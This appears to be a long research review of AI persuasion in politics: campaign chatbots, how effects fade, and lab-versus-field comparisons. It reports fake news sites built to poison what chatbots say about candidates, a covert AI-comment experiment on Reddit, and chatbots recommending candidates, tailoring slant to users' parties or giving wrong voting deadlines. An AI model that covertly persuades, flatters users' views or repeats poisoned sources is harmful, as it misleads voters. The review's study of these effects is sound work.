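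Campaigns were willing to pay for the technology. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, spent $170,000 with Daisychain, which sells AI text conversations. But some others in the texting business told NPR, in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), that political texts are a limited and annoying tool and that AI won't improve them.

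Parsi used his campaign's chatbot partly to find voters he could try to persuade himself. The campaign received every transcript, and he phoned voters whom the software had rated as strongly opposed to him. Measuring only the chatbot's own persuasiveness would leave out any effect those calls had on the campaign's results.

No independent evaluation of AI texting in the midterms seems to have appeared by late November 2026. Reporting since the election has dealt more with AI-made advertisements. In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), analysts and strategists judge that at least $187 million of such advertising made little difference. Their main evidence is that many of the candidates it supported lost, but those candidates might have lost by more without it, so the losses don't measure the advertising's effect. Conventional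 texts are a somewhat better guide to what texting can achieve, and research described in Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* suggests that they raise turnout slightly.

The most obvious way to evaluate AI texting, comparing people who were texted with people who weren't, would probably fail. Suppose a firm texts a random half of a voter list, 1.2 per cent of those people have a conversation, and each conversation raises support by five points. Support in the texted half would rise by only about 0.06 points. Detecting that reliably would take a survey of more than ten million people in each half. The firm could instead randomly assign people who reply to either the persuasive chatbot or a neutral one. Detecting a five-point difference between those two groups would take about 1,600 follow-up survey respondents in each. A vendor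 such as Vector Political, with 35,000 conversations, would have had plenty of people for this test.

### What people think of AI canvassing

Knowing that a campaign uses AI might also put people off replying. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied how 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom reacted to a description of a campaign contacting people about an issue that mattered to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether the people contacted would talk to a human or a chatbot.

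They found an "AI penalty" in both countries. People rated contact by a chatbot as less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. People also thought worse of the organisation behind the chatbot and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future.

The AI penalty did not extend to the sixth outcome, willingness to take part in the conversation, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that it would. In their earlier work, people were less willing to join political discussions run by AI. An openly persuasive purpose lowered ratings on the same five outcomes in both countries, and in Britain it also reduced willingness to take part.

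The result is somewhat reassuring for campaigns that have to disclose their use of AI. Earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues found that the label barely changed how much a conversation persuaded people, and this one suggests that it may not reduce the number who agree to talk either. However, participants were only imagining an invitation, and it is easier to say yes to a conversation than to have one. Real reply rates may also be so low that a small drop matters. If a label cut replies from 1.2 to 0.9 per cent, a campaign would lose a quarter of its conversations, but a survey of 1,800 people about their intentions could easily miss such a small change.

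The penalty could still affect recruitment over time, because people who decide to avoid future contact may ignore the next text, whoever sends it. If the opening text discloses AI use, a campaign that texts three million people to talk to 35,000 also tells the other 2,965,000 or so that it may be using AI. Some of them will presumably think less of the candidate, and nobody has accounted for that when estimating the cost per persuaded voter.

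### When voters start the conversation

Far more people consult general-purpose chatbots about elections than reply to campaigns. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, cites surveys in which 8 to 40 per cent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. The lower figure, from the Pew Research Center, corresponds to about 21 million people, roughly 600 times the number of conversations Vector Political reported.

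Recruitment costs nothing here, so a tiny average shift is enough to matter. Moving each of 21 million users by a sixtieth of a point, which is too small a shift for any persuasion experiment to detect, would have the same total effect as moving someone by ten points in each of Vector Political's 35,000 conversations.

Some users want help deciding how to vote, as well as facts. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study") describes a study by Yale researchers of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least once a week. In October 2026, participants discussed their state's Senate race with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and 36 per cent asked for help choosing a candidate. When users had described their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. The 36 per cent figure is much too high for voters in general, because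 participants already used chatbots regularly and were taking part in a study about elections.

The Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT gave outright voting recommendations far less often. In the last days before the election, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races let software send a fixed set of questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The most likely reason for the gap is that the Yale participants could explain their views over several messages and press for an answer. An audit that sends single questions may therefore miss the conversations in which a chatbot has the most influence.

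The same audit tested how ChatGPT's answers change when it can use its memory of the user. Two language models rated the political slant of each answer without being told whether memory was on. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, mostly through changes in emphasis. The audit did not measure users' opinions, so the effect on users is unknown, but a slant towards the side they already favour would persuade few of them to switch.

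A slant towards one party for every user would be different, and whoever shapes the answers would control it. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes how the Princeton team repeated its questions about a week after the election, now asking whom the user should have voted for. Before the vote, 78 per cent of answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Afterwards none did, and the share of answers that named a better-matching candidate rose from 0.3 to 5.5 per cent. The new wording may explain some of the change. The loss of the citations more likely reflects a decision at OpenAI, and it changed the answers for every user in the audit without anyone sending a text or buying an advertisement.

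Companies can also influence voters without meaning to. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that researchers put real voters' questions to seven AI products in October 2026. They found that 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong registration deadline. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some tests had bypassed the ordinary app and its safeguards. The researchers replied that a separate check through the web version gave similar results.

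Outsiders have to influence chatbots through the material that chatbots read. According to Hindustan Times, campaigns now design their websites so that AI systems can easily extract their contents, and adding information to a candidate's page on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, can change what chatbots say. The cybersecurity firm VisionHeight also found dozens of apparently AI-generated sites that posed as local newspapers and seemed designed to make chatbots describe certain candidates favourably. The operators don't need voters to visit these sites, as long as the chatbots that voters consult treat the sites as news.

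## How effects fade, accumulate and carry over into action

A campaign that changes someone's mind in September needs the change to last until the vote. In the population formula, retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains, and researchers estimate it by surveying the same participants again. AI studies have found retention of 14 per cent to about 100 per cent, depending partly on the topic and the delay before the follow-up survey.

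### What is left after weeks or months

The longest follow-up found the smallest share of the original effect remaining. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people who had talked to their AI and human persuaders to rate the same issues again, and 2,782 did so, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

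Other teams that studied political opinions waited four to six weeks and found that between a third and a little over half of the effect remained. Outside politics, some effects have hardly faded. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to a chatbot lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent, and that the effect was just as large two months later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reported that a conversation made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the difference from the control group was the same after two weeks.

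| Study | Topic | Delay | Effect at first, then later | Share left | Participants who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | UK policy | 5–10 months | 12.9, then 1.9 points | 14% | 69% |
| The same study, human persuaders | UK policy | 5–10 months | 7.3, then 0.4 points | 5% | 69% |
| Chen and colleagues | Benefits for undocumented immigrants | 5 weeks | 0.363, then 0.206 on a five-point scale | 57% | 66% |
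| Hackenburg and colleagues, levers experiments | UK political issues | 1 month | – | 36–42% | – |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential election | about 41 days | 2.9, then about 1.0 points | 34% | – |
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | about 20% less belief both times | about 100% | – |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 0.187 both times | about 100% | – |

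These percentages are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for AI's remaining effect in the longest follow-up runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or from 3 to 26 per cent of the original effect. Chen and colleagues' standard error implies a range of about 39 to 74 per cent for their estimate. Both ranges would be wider if they allowed for uncertainty in the immediate effect.

About a third of participants in these two studies didn't return. On the pessimistic assumption that the effect vanished completely among them, the 57 per cent would fall to about 37 and the 14 per cent to about 10. Hackenburg and colleagues found no difference in return rates between the AI and human groups, but they had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to a plan for it before seeing the data.

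Effects probably fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40 per cent of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01 per cent would be left after ten months, not 14 per cent. The 40 and 14 per cent figures come from different experiments, so this comparison is rough, but older research suggests the same pattern. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of newspaper opinion pieces whose effects halved in about ten days and then held steady for up to a month. A forecaster who assumes that effects keep fading at the first month's rate is therefore likely to underestimate the influence left after half a year.

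Measured retention can also fall because the control group's beliefs change. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) analyses an experiment in which a chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions. By the two-month follow-up, belief in the misconception had risen by 6.0 points among people who received the correction, as its effect faded, but had fallen by 9.8 points in the control group, who had talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic. The gap between the groups therefore shrank by 15.8 points, and the control group accounted for about 62 per cent of that. This split is uncertain because some participants dropped out. If the control participants who dropped out believed the misconception 30 points more strongly than the analysis assumed, the control group's share would be 39 per cent.

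### Why some changes last longer

Baum and colleagues suggest that changes in opinion fade faster when people are likely to meet conflicting information in everyday life. In the studies they cite, the effects of campaign advertising, reporting on climate science and corrections of COVID-19 misinformation faded fairly quickly. The results in the table fit this reasonably well. Americans who talked to a chatbot about Trump and Harris in late summer 2024 then heard from both campaigns for weeks, while few people argue publicly against intellectual humility.

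Conspiracy beliefs may also respond to specific explanations, such as an ordinary reason for a suspicious photograph, which people may remember better than a good argument for a tax. However, *Just the Facts* (2026), which repeats the conspiracy experiment with some changes, warns that the effect may partly reflect how researchers measured belief. Participants in the original experiment rated their belief just after writing out the evidence for it, so one version of the new experiment asks for the rating first.

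Within a topic, the type of argument could affect how long attitude changes last too. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, a GPT-3.5 chatbot argued about free trade and legal markets in kidneys. Most of the changes remained after a week, but how well they lasted after that depended on the kind of argument the chatbot had used.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of topic, because the studies also differ in their delays, models and samples. Measured retention can vary a lot even when the topic stays the same. Baum and colleagues ran two experiments about breaking up large technology companies, measuring how many of nine companies people wanted to break up. In the video experiment, a clip from the left-leaning channel MSNBC raised the number by 0.49, and 0.23 of that remained a week later. In the text experiment, articles in MSNBC's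 format raised it by 0.17, and the estimated effect was 0.24 a week later. The apparent growth is well within the range of chance, as are many of the differences between topics.

### Repeated conversations

A person who uses a chatbot every week may hear the same case many times. Suppose each conversation adds $e$ points, and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. Straight after conversation $n$, the total is:

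$$e\,(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{n-1})=e\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40 per cent of the effect lasted to the next month (both invented values), the total would be 10 points after one conversation, 14 after two and 15.6 after three. It would level off near 16.7, where each month's fading cancels the gain. Repetition would raise the peak by up to two-thirds and, more usefully for a campaign, keep the effect from fading before the vote.

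This assumes that the tenth conversation would persuade as well as the first. It probably wouldn't, since people have less to learn from arguments they have already heard. To measure what a second exposure adds, Baum and colleagues had people read one article in each of two weeks, either against legalising marijuana, in favour of it, or about grocery shopping. Each of the nine resulting combinations had at most 148 people. The estimated effect of two articles from the right-leaning Fox News was so imprecise that its interval ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one.

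They then calculated how large a better experiment would have to be. Even if the second article had as much effect as the first, a study restricted to Fox News would need 11,028 people, and one with all nine combinations would need 33,083. If the second article added only half as much as the first, the smaller study would need about 44,000 people, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference researchers want to detect.

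Baum and colleagues conclude that experiments can't realistically measure accumulation for this kind of media. It may be easier to measure for AI conversations because their immediate effects are much larger. If one conversation moves people by 10 points and a second adds 5, a study could detect the extra 5 with about 400 people in each group, assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The study would have to recruit more people to allow for dropout, but still far fewer than the levers experiments did.

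Repetition can also backfire. In *Two faces of message repetition*, So and Song (2023) repeatedly showed 845 people messages about limiting climate change. For people who already favoured the messages, repetition made them easier to process and less tiring, and so more persuasive. The messages became harder to process and more tiring for people who viewed them unfavourably, and that group's support for climate measures fell. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* describes the unfavourable group as having an unfavourable view of scientific authority. So and Song measured tiredness and ease of processing but did not assign them at random, so the evidence that they explain the effects of repetition is weaker than the evidence for the effects themselves.

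Other research on repetition gives mixed results. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* (2024), people who saw advertisements about distracted driving daily for almost two weeks thought more about the messages and resisted them more, but their attitudes did not change. *How a climate science believer could become a skeptic* (Gersema, 2024) describes an experiment in which even firm believers in climate science found sceptical claims truer the second time they saw them. Familiarity may make short claims more convincing without doing the same for demands to change one's behaviour.

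Experiments with repeated AI conversations give hints about how effects accumulate, but no good estimate. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults discuss one topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. They recorded how far participants felt their opinions had changed, but had no comparison group and told the models to point out fallacies in participants' arguments rather than defend a fixed position. The most useful figure for a forecaster is that only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered (31 per cent) finished all four conversations, even though they belonged to a survey panel.

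Some evidence suggests that people grow more receptive to an AI as they keep talking to it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who discussed misinformation with an AI over a month, and their rate of agreement with it rose from 20.9 to 28.5 per cent. But in a quiz experiment, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the AI became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while human persuaders did not. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that within a single long conversation, participants changed their stance less often as it went on, and rarely after the twentieth turn.

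A quiz player may find out that the AI gives bad advice, but someone who talks with it about politics isn't told which answers are correct. So the quiz result may not predict much about the influence of an assistant that slants its political answers for months.

### When the other side replies

Opposing messages can cancel each other. In the updating model, suppose the undecided person who starts at 50 reads a message arguing for 80, and then an equally reliable one arguing for 20. The first message moves them up 9.2 points, and the second moves them back down by the same amount. They are back at 50 but surer of their view. Their standard deviation has fallen from 20 to about 14.6, so another message arguing for 80 would move them only 5.7 points. Two evenly matched campaigns could therefore leave opinion where it was but make it harder to shift.

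AI conversations might not have this hardening effect. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken participants' existing views. The conversations left people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that the AI could make them more confident. In the model, a less confident person is easier to persuade, so a chatbot that raises doubts may help whichever campaign reaches that person next.

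Because persuasive effects fade, the side that speaks later has an advantage. If one side moved a voter by 10 points a month ago and 40 per cent of that effect remains, the voter is still 4 points towards that side. An opposing message that moves the voter 10 points today then leaves them 6 points closer to the opponent than where they started. A campaign that spends its whole budget early could therefore lose to an equally persuasive rival that waits.

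Very few people would hear from both sides' chatbots, though. If each talked to a random 1.2 per cent of voters, about 144 in every million would talk to both. The two campaigns would mostly move different people in opposite directions, and their total effects would cancel out only if they had similar reach and persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that if both sides depend on the same few AI systems, the companies that build them could tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

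### Getting people to act

Many campaigns care less about opinions than about signatures, money and votes. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured AI's effect on behaviour directly, in two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. In conversations averaging seven minutes, AI models urged participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation.

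Compared with a neutral chat, the AI conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also made people 11.3 and 6.1 points more likely to direct a donation to the petition's sponsor when they could choose another charity. Effects on effort were weaker. In a task where people could click up to 100 times to raise more money, the AI conversation added 2.3 clicks, and this result was no longer statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, was excluded.

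The conversations also changed attitudes, but the versions that changed attitudes the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on so few points. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with correlations from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. So the experiments found no evidence that attitude effects predict behaviour effects, but they don't rule out a moderate link.

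The comparison of strategies is better evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on action can differ. Telling the AI to use information about the issue in its arguments was among the best ways to change attitudes, yet it produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. A combined strategy that let the AI choose among several techniques produced the largest, 23.7 points. Anyone who ranks models or prompts by attitude change could therefore choose the wrong one for mobilising people, although in these experiments the mistake would have reduced the increase in signing by only a few points.

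Attitudes also changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already had. Supporters are also the people most likely to talk to a campaign's chatbot, so for actions, the shortcut of multiplying average exposure by average effect could give too low a total. If 15 per cent of the 9,000 aligned people who talked to the chatbot in the invented campaign signed something they would not otherwise have signed, the campaign would gain 1,350 signatures.

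### Donations, and why votes are different

Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 in their fourth experiment with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. The AI or a canvasser talked by text with participants, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Among 2,888 people, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give and obtained larger gifts from those who did.

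The experiment compared typed appeals fairly, but canvassers normally talk to people in person. The stakes were also much lower than in their usual work. Between 2016 and 2023, the firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36.50 each. Giving an extra 21 pence from a bonus the researchers have just handed over is a real choice, but people may be less willing to give £36.50 of their own money.

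About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and could donate again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The control group had only 341 people to begin with, so the study could have missed a difference of a few pence. Still, the second decision involved the same small sum and was just as easy as the first, and the AI's large initial advantage was gone.

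A voter usually has to act days or weeks after any conversation, and may have to register, find a polling place and make time to go. Participants in both studies could act within minutes, while the arguments were fresh and the researchers' website was open. The researchers also presented the decision to them, and no rival petition or party was asking for the opposite.

Petition experiments may be better evidence about turnout than about which candidate people choose. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed, much as a campaign gets its own supporters to the polls. To switch sides, a voter has to reject a candidate they had preferred, often one from their own party, and nobody in the petition experiments had to give up anything comparable.

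## How survey effects compare with effects in the field

Chen and colleagues had to rely on experts' guesses for the field discount they applied to their video, with a median of 14 per cent. To measure the discount, researchers have to deliver much the same message in a survey and in ordinary life, and find out who received it outside the survey. A few studies of news coverage come close to doing this.

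### The same facts in a survey and on the news

Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, used two US government announcements whose content they could predict. In March 2007, they told randomly chosen survey participants that the trust fund for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, would run out in 2018, and the one for Social Security, the state pension, in 2040. The following month, the programmes' trustees published their annual report, and 54 newspaper and television stories made essentially the same comparison. Barabas and Jerit then surveyed people who hadn't received the message in the first survey. In 2008, they did the same with a new citizenship test for immigrants.

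Across the whole sample, the announcements had almost no effect. The share of people who knew which fund would run out first went from 47 to 45 per cent in one survey and from 35 to 38 per cent in another. The share who knew about the citizenship test went from 25 to 26 per cent.

Most people probably never came across the news. Only about 30 per cent in the first Medicare survey, and 27 per cent in the citizenship survey, mainly used a news source that had carried the facts. Barabas and Jerit subtracted the change among everyone else from the change among people who used those sources. The second Medicare survey hadn't asked about news sources, so they used a college degree as a rough substitute.

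| Outcome | Survey experiment, points | People exposed to the news, points |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Medicare (first survey) | 15 | 13 |
| Knowledge, Medicare (second survey) | 22 | 9 |
| Knowledge, citizenship test | 15 | 11 |
| **Average for knowledge** | **17.3** | **11.0** |
| Belief that Medicare is in crisis | 11 | 8 |
| Doubt about future Medicare benefits | 4 | −6 |
| Belief that immigrants won't take jobs | 6 | 2 |
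| **Average for beliefs** | **7.0** | **1.3** |

These averages imply that effects were about 63 per cent smaller in the field for knowledge and 19 per cent smaller for beliefs. Both estimates are very uncertain. Combining the standard errors in the paper gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 20 points for the average knowledge effect among exposed people, and −6 to 9 points for the average belief effect. Each interval includes the full survey effect, so the effects may not have shrunk. Barabas and Jerit describe the differences as statistically marginal and say their samples were too small.

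The estimates may also be too low, because the calculation counts people who usually watch a channel as exposed even if they missed the evening it covered Medicare. Some of the apparent discount is therefore due to a lack of exposure.

If effects on beliefs do shrink more than effects on knowledge, a likely reason is that forming a belief takes more thought than remembering a fact. A person can remember that Medicare's fund will run out first without concluding that the programme is in crisis. Barabas and Jerit suggest that survey participants digest information more thoroughly than people who see it on the news. The 19 per cent figure is more relevant to AI persuasion experiments because they mostly measure attitudes. However, chatbot users have to write replies, which may make them think harder than people who see a news report.

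### Free newspapers in Tallahassee

In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) ran a laboratory experiment and a field experiment in Tallahassee, Florida, during the same weeks. They selected 12,000 registered voters there who didn't subscribe to the local newspaper and randomly assigned half to each experiment.

In the field experiment, a random half of the households received the Sunday paper free for a month, and everyone received a survey by post after the second Sunday. The researchers offered the laboratory group $30 to come to a university campus. A random half of those who came read four stories from the first two Sunday papers, mostly about the governor's plans to cut spending and state jobs. Everyone who came then answered the same questions as the field group.

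The laboratory stories had a detectable effect on 6 of the 17 outcomes, and the free newspapers affected none of those six. Approval of the governor was 32 per cent in the laboratory's control group and 23 per cent among those who read the stories. In the field, it was 26 per cent without the free paper and 27 per cent with it. On the five questions that all four stories addressed, the average effect in the field was 0.4 points, about 5 per cent of the 8.2-point effect in the laboratory and in the same direction.

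However, Jerit and colleagues couldn't measure who had read the stories, so the 5 per cent is not a field discount in the sense used here. The field estimate for the governor's approval has a standard error of about three points, so it is compatible with a fall of up to five points. If half of the people with a free paper had read the stories, and the stories had lowered their approval by the full nine points, the average fall would have been 4.5 points, which the experiment can't rule out. The stories may have had almost no effect on people who read them at home, or many people may not have read them.

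Time also accounts for some of the gap. Laboratory participants answered within minutes, but the field group answered days or weeks after the papers arrived. The laboratory and field effects differed significantly on four questions, and three of those differences were no longer significant when the researchers looked only at the 448 people who returned the survey early. This is weak evidence by itself, since a smaller sample makes any difference harder to detect. But the correlation between laboratory and field effects also rose in this group, from 0.21 to 0.43, which suggests that some of the effect had faded before the later responders answered.

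### Whether stronger messages stay stronger

Coppock and Green (2015) reached a more favourable verdict in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*. They started with about 80 papers and kept 12 pairs of experiments that researchers had explicitly set out to compare. The rank correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the effects came in the same order in both settings. A later note, *Errata*, corrects some secondary figures but leaves this one unchanged.

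A rank correlation measures whether effects fall in the same order, not whether they are the same size. If every field effect were a tenth of the matching laboratory effect, the correlation would still be 1. Coppock and Green used ranks because many of the outcomes had no common scale. One pair, for example, compared the number of computer mazes people solved with how fast children ran.

Only two of the 12 pairs concern political messages. The others cover topics such as bribery, charitable giving and splitting a restaurant bill. The Tallahassee experiment is one of the two political pairs, and Coppock and Green included only one of its 17 outcomes so that it wouldn't dominate the result. When all 17 are included, the correlation falls to 0.56. Coppock and Green also warn that researchers and journals may prefer to publish striking cases of agreement or disagreement.

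A larger review by the psychologist Greg Mitchell covered 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field?* *The Psychologist* reports that the overall correlation between laboratory and field effects was around 0.7, but only 0.53 in social psychology, the branch closest to persuasion research. In 14 per cent of all comparisons, the two effects went in opposite directions. Occupational psychology had only 2 such reversals in 71 comparisons, so the rate across the other branches must have been nearly one in five.

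So experiments are probably a better guide to which of two methods persuades more than to how much either will persuade in practice. They are useful for comparing very different methods, but much less so for ranking AI models with similar survey effects, as the newer models had on college fees. With a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7, such models could easily rank in a different order in the field.

### Campaigns before general elections

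Field experiments with real campaigns usually have no survey counterpart, but they show what ordinary persuasion achieves. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 experiments in which US campaigns tried to persuade voters, mostly by post, by phone or in person. Forty came from earlier research, and Kalla and Broockman ran the other nine with Working America, a canvassing organisation. Those nine increased the evidence on personal contact more than tenfold. In both sets, the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero.

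Kalla and Broockman explain this partly by pretreatment, as with Trump and Harris, and partly by the fact that most people vote according to party label. They therefore expected persuasion to work in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't separate the options, and in the experiments it did. Contact many months before a general election also worked at first, but the effect faded before people voted. Close to the election, the same methods usually had no effect, even immediately after the contact.

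The campaigns' zero effect is probably due partly to the kind of contest. Lin and colleagues found that persuading Americans about presidential candidates is hard even when they have to listen. Without a survey version of the same canvassing, we can't tell how much the field setting reduced the effect.

Some groups of voters may also respond even when the average effect is zero. Working America sometimes ran experiments early in a campaign to find such groups, then concentrated on them. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that this won an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state, compared with targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. A campaign whose chatbot has tens of thousands of conversations could run the same kind of experiment cheaply, although the method didn't find persuadable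 voters in every election.

### Longer conversations at the door

The best-known exception to these small effects is deep canvassing. A canvasser spends around ten minutes asking about a voter's experiences, listens without judging, and often shares a personal story. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested it on 501 voters in Miami for *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). Some voters talked to a canvasser about transgender people and the rest about recycling. Those who talked about transgender people became more accepting of them, and the change lasted at least three months.

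The recycling conversations allow a comparison between people who all opened the door. The result is therefore the effect on people the canvassers reached, undiluted by those who weren't at home. But everyone had also agreed to answer surveys before the canvassers came, so the sample leaves out people who refuse surveys.

*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three more experiments, with 6,869 voters, about transgender people and immigrants without legal status. In the first, conversations that relied on arguments alone had no detectable effect. When canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale, that is two points.

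In the longest follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect had also shrunk to about two points. This match may be a coincidence, since the issues and samples are so different, but it suggests that a small lasting effect from a conversation is realistic outside a survey.

The failure of the arguments-only conversations is a bigger problem for forecasts based on AI experiments, since chatbots persuade survey participants mainly by giving them many facts and arguments. Perhaps canvassers couldn't supply enough facts to make a difference, or perhaps survey participants take arguments more seriously than they would at home. Researchers would need to test a fact-heavy persuader in both settings to separate these explanations.

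### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In *Consuming cross-cutting media causes learning and moderates attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2022) combined forced exposure with a natural setting. They recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and offered a random group $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of CNN, its more liberal rival, in September 2020. They used quizzes to check that participants were watching. A participant who did all the viewing for four weeks would have earned $420.

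Most participants were strong conservatives, but watching CNN for a month shifted their beliefs by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points on several subjects that the two channels had covered differently. For example, they became more likely to believe that COVID-19 could cause lasting illness and more supportive of voting by post. Two months after the payments ended, the effects had largely faded and most participants had returned to their old viewing habits.

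The participants watched at home during a presidential campaign and could still talk to friends or read other news. Competing messages and everyday distractions therefore didn't prevent persuasion, even of people with firm views. But the participants each received many hours of material and would have watched almost none of it without being paid. This suggests that persuasion would be harder for someone who has to buy people's attention than for someone who already has it.

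### Publication bias and different treatments

Effects can also shrink between early studies and large-scale use for reasons unrelated to the setting. In *RCTs to Scale*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared two sets of trials of nudges, which are small changes in how organisations present a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. In 26 trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisation wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two teams working with US government bodies, which covered 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points.

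The second figure is 16 per cent of the first, which is close to the experts' guess about how much effects shrink in the field. But the academic trials also took place in real settings, so moving from a survey to the field can't explain the gap.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. A small trial can produce a statistically significant result only if its estimate is large, so if journals mostly publish significant results, the small trials they publish will tend to overestimate the effect. Most of the remaining gap arose because the two groups of researchers tested different kinds of nudges.

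The academic average is 8.7 points and the government trials' average is 1.4, a gap of 7.3 points. Removing 70 per cent of that gap would lower the academic figure to about 3.6. The government trials' effect would then be 39 per cent of the academic effect, and much of the remaining difference would come from the treatments themselves.

Publication bias is probably a minor problem for the largest AI experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tested thousands of people and found effects many times larger than their standard errors, so chance can't explain much of the result. A small early study of a single chatbot is more suspect. Differences in treatment are a serious problem for both large and small studies, since a campaign will rarely use the exact prompt, model and conversation length that researchers tested.

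### An AI experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran the closest thing to a large field test of AI persuasion. Without the participants' knowledge, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind, even partly.

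*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' summary of the experiment, reports how often each kind of comment earned one:

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| AI, given personal traits inferred about the poster | 18% (13 to 25) |
| AI, given only the post | 17% (12 to 23) |
| AI, trained to match the forum's style | 9% (5 to 14) |
| Direct replies by human users | 3% (2 to 3) |

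The AI appears three to six times as persuasive as people in these figures, but the comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI versions, while human users chose where to comment and how much effort to put in. Many of their replies must have been casual. The comparison with the forum's experts, who had each earned at least 30 deltas, is more demanding. The personalised AI had a higher success rate than about 98 per cent of them.

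Another weakness is that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest were later deleted. The forum's moderators remove posts whose authors seem unwilling to reconsider, so the remaining posts may have come from unusually persuadable people. If the three AI groups were the same size, the AI earned about 70 deltas. Even if it had earned none on the deleted posts, its success rate would have been between 6 and 7 per cent, about twice the human rate, although deletions could have inflated the human rate too.

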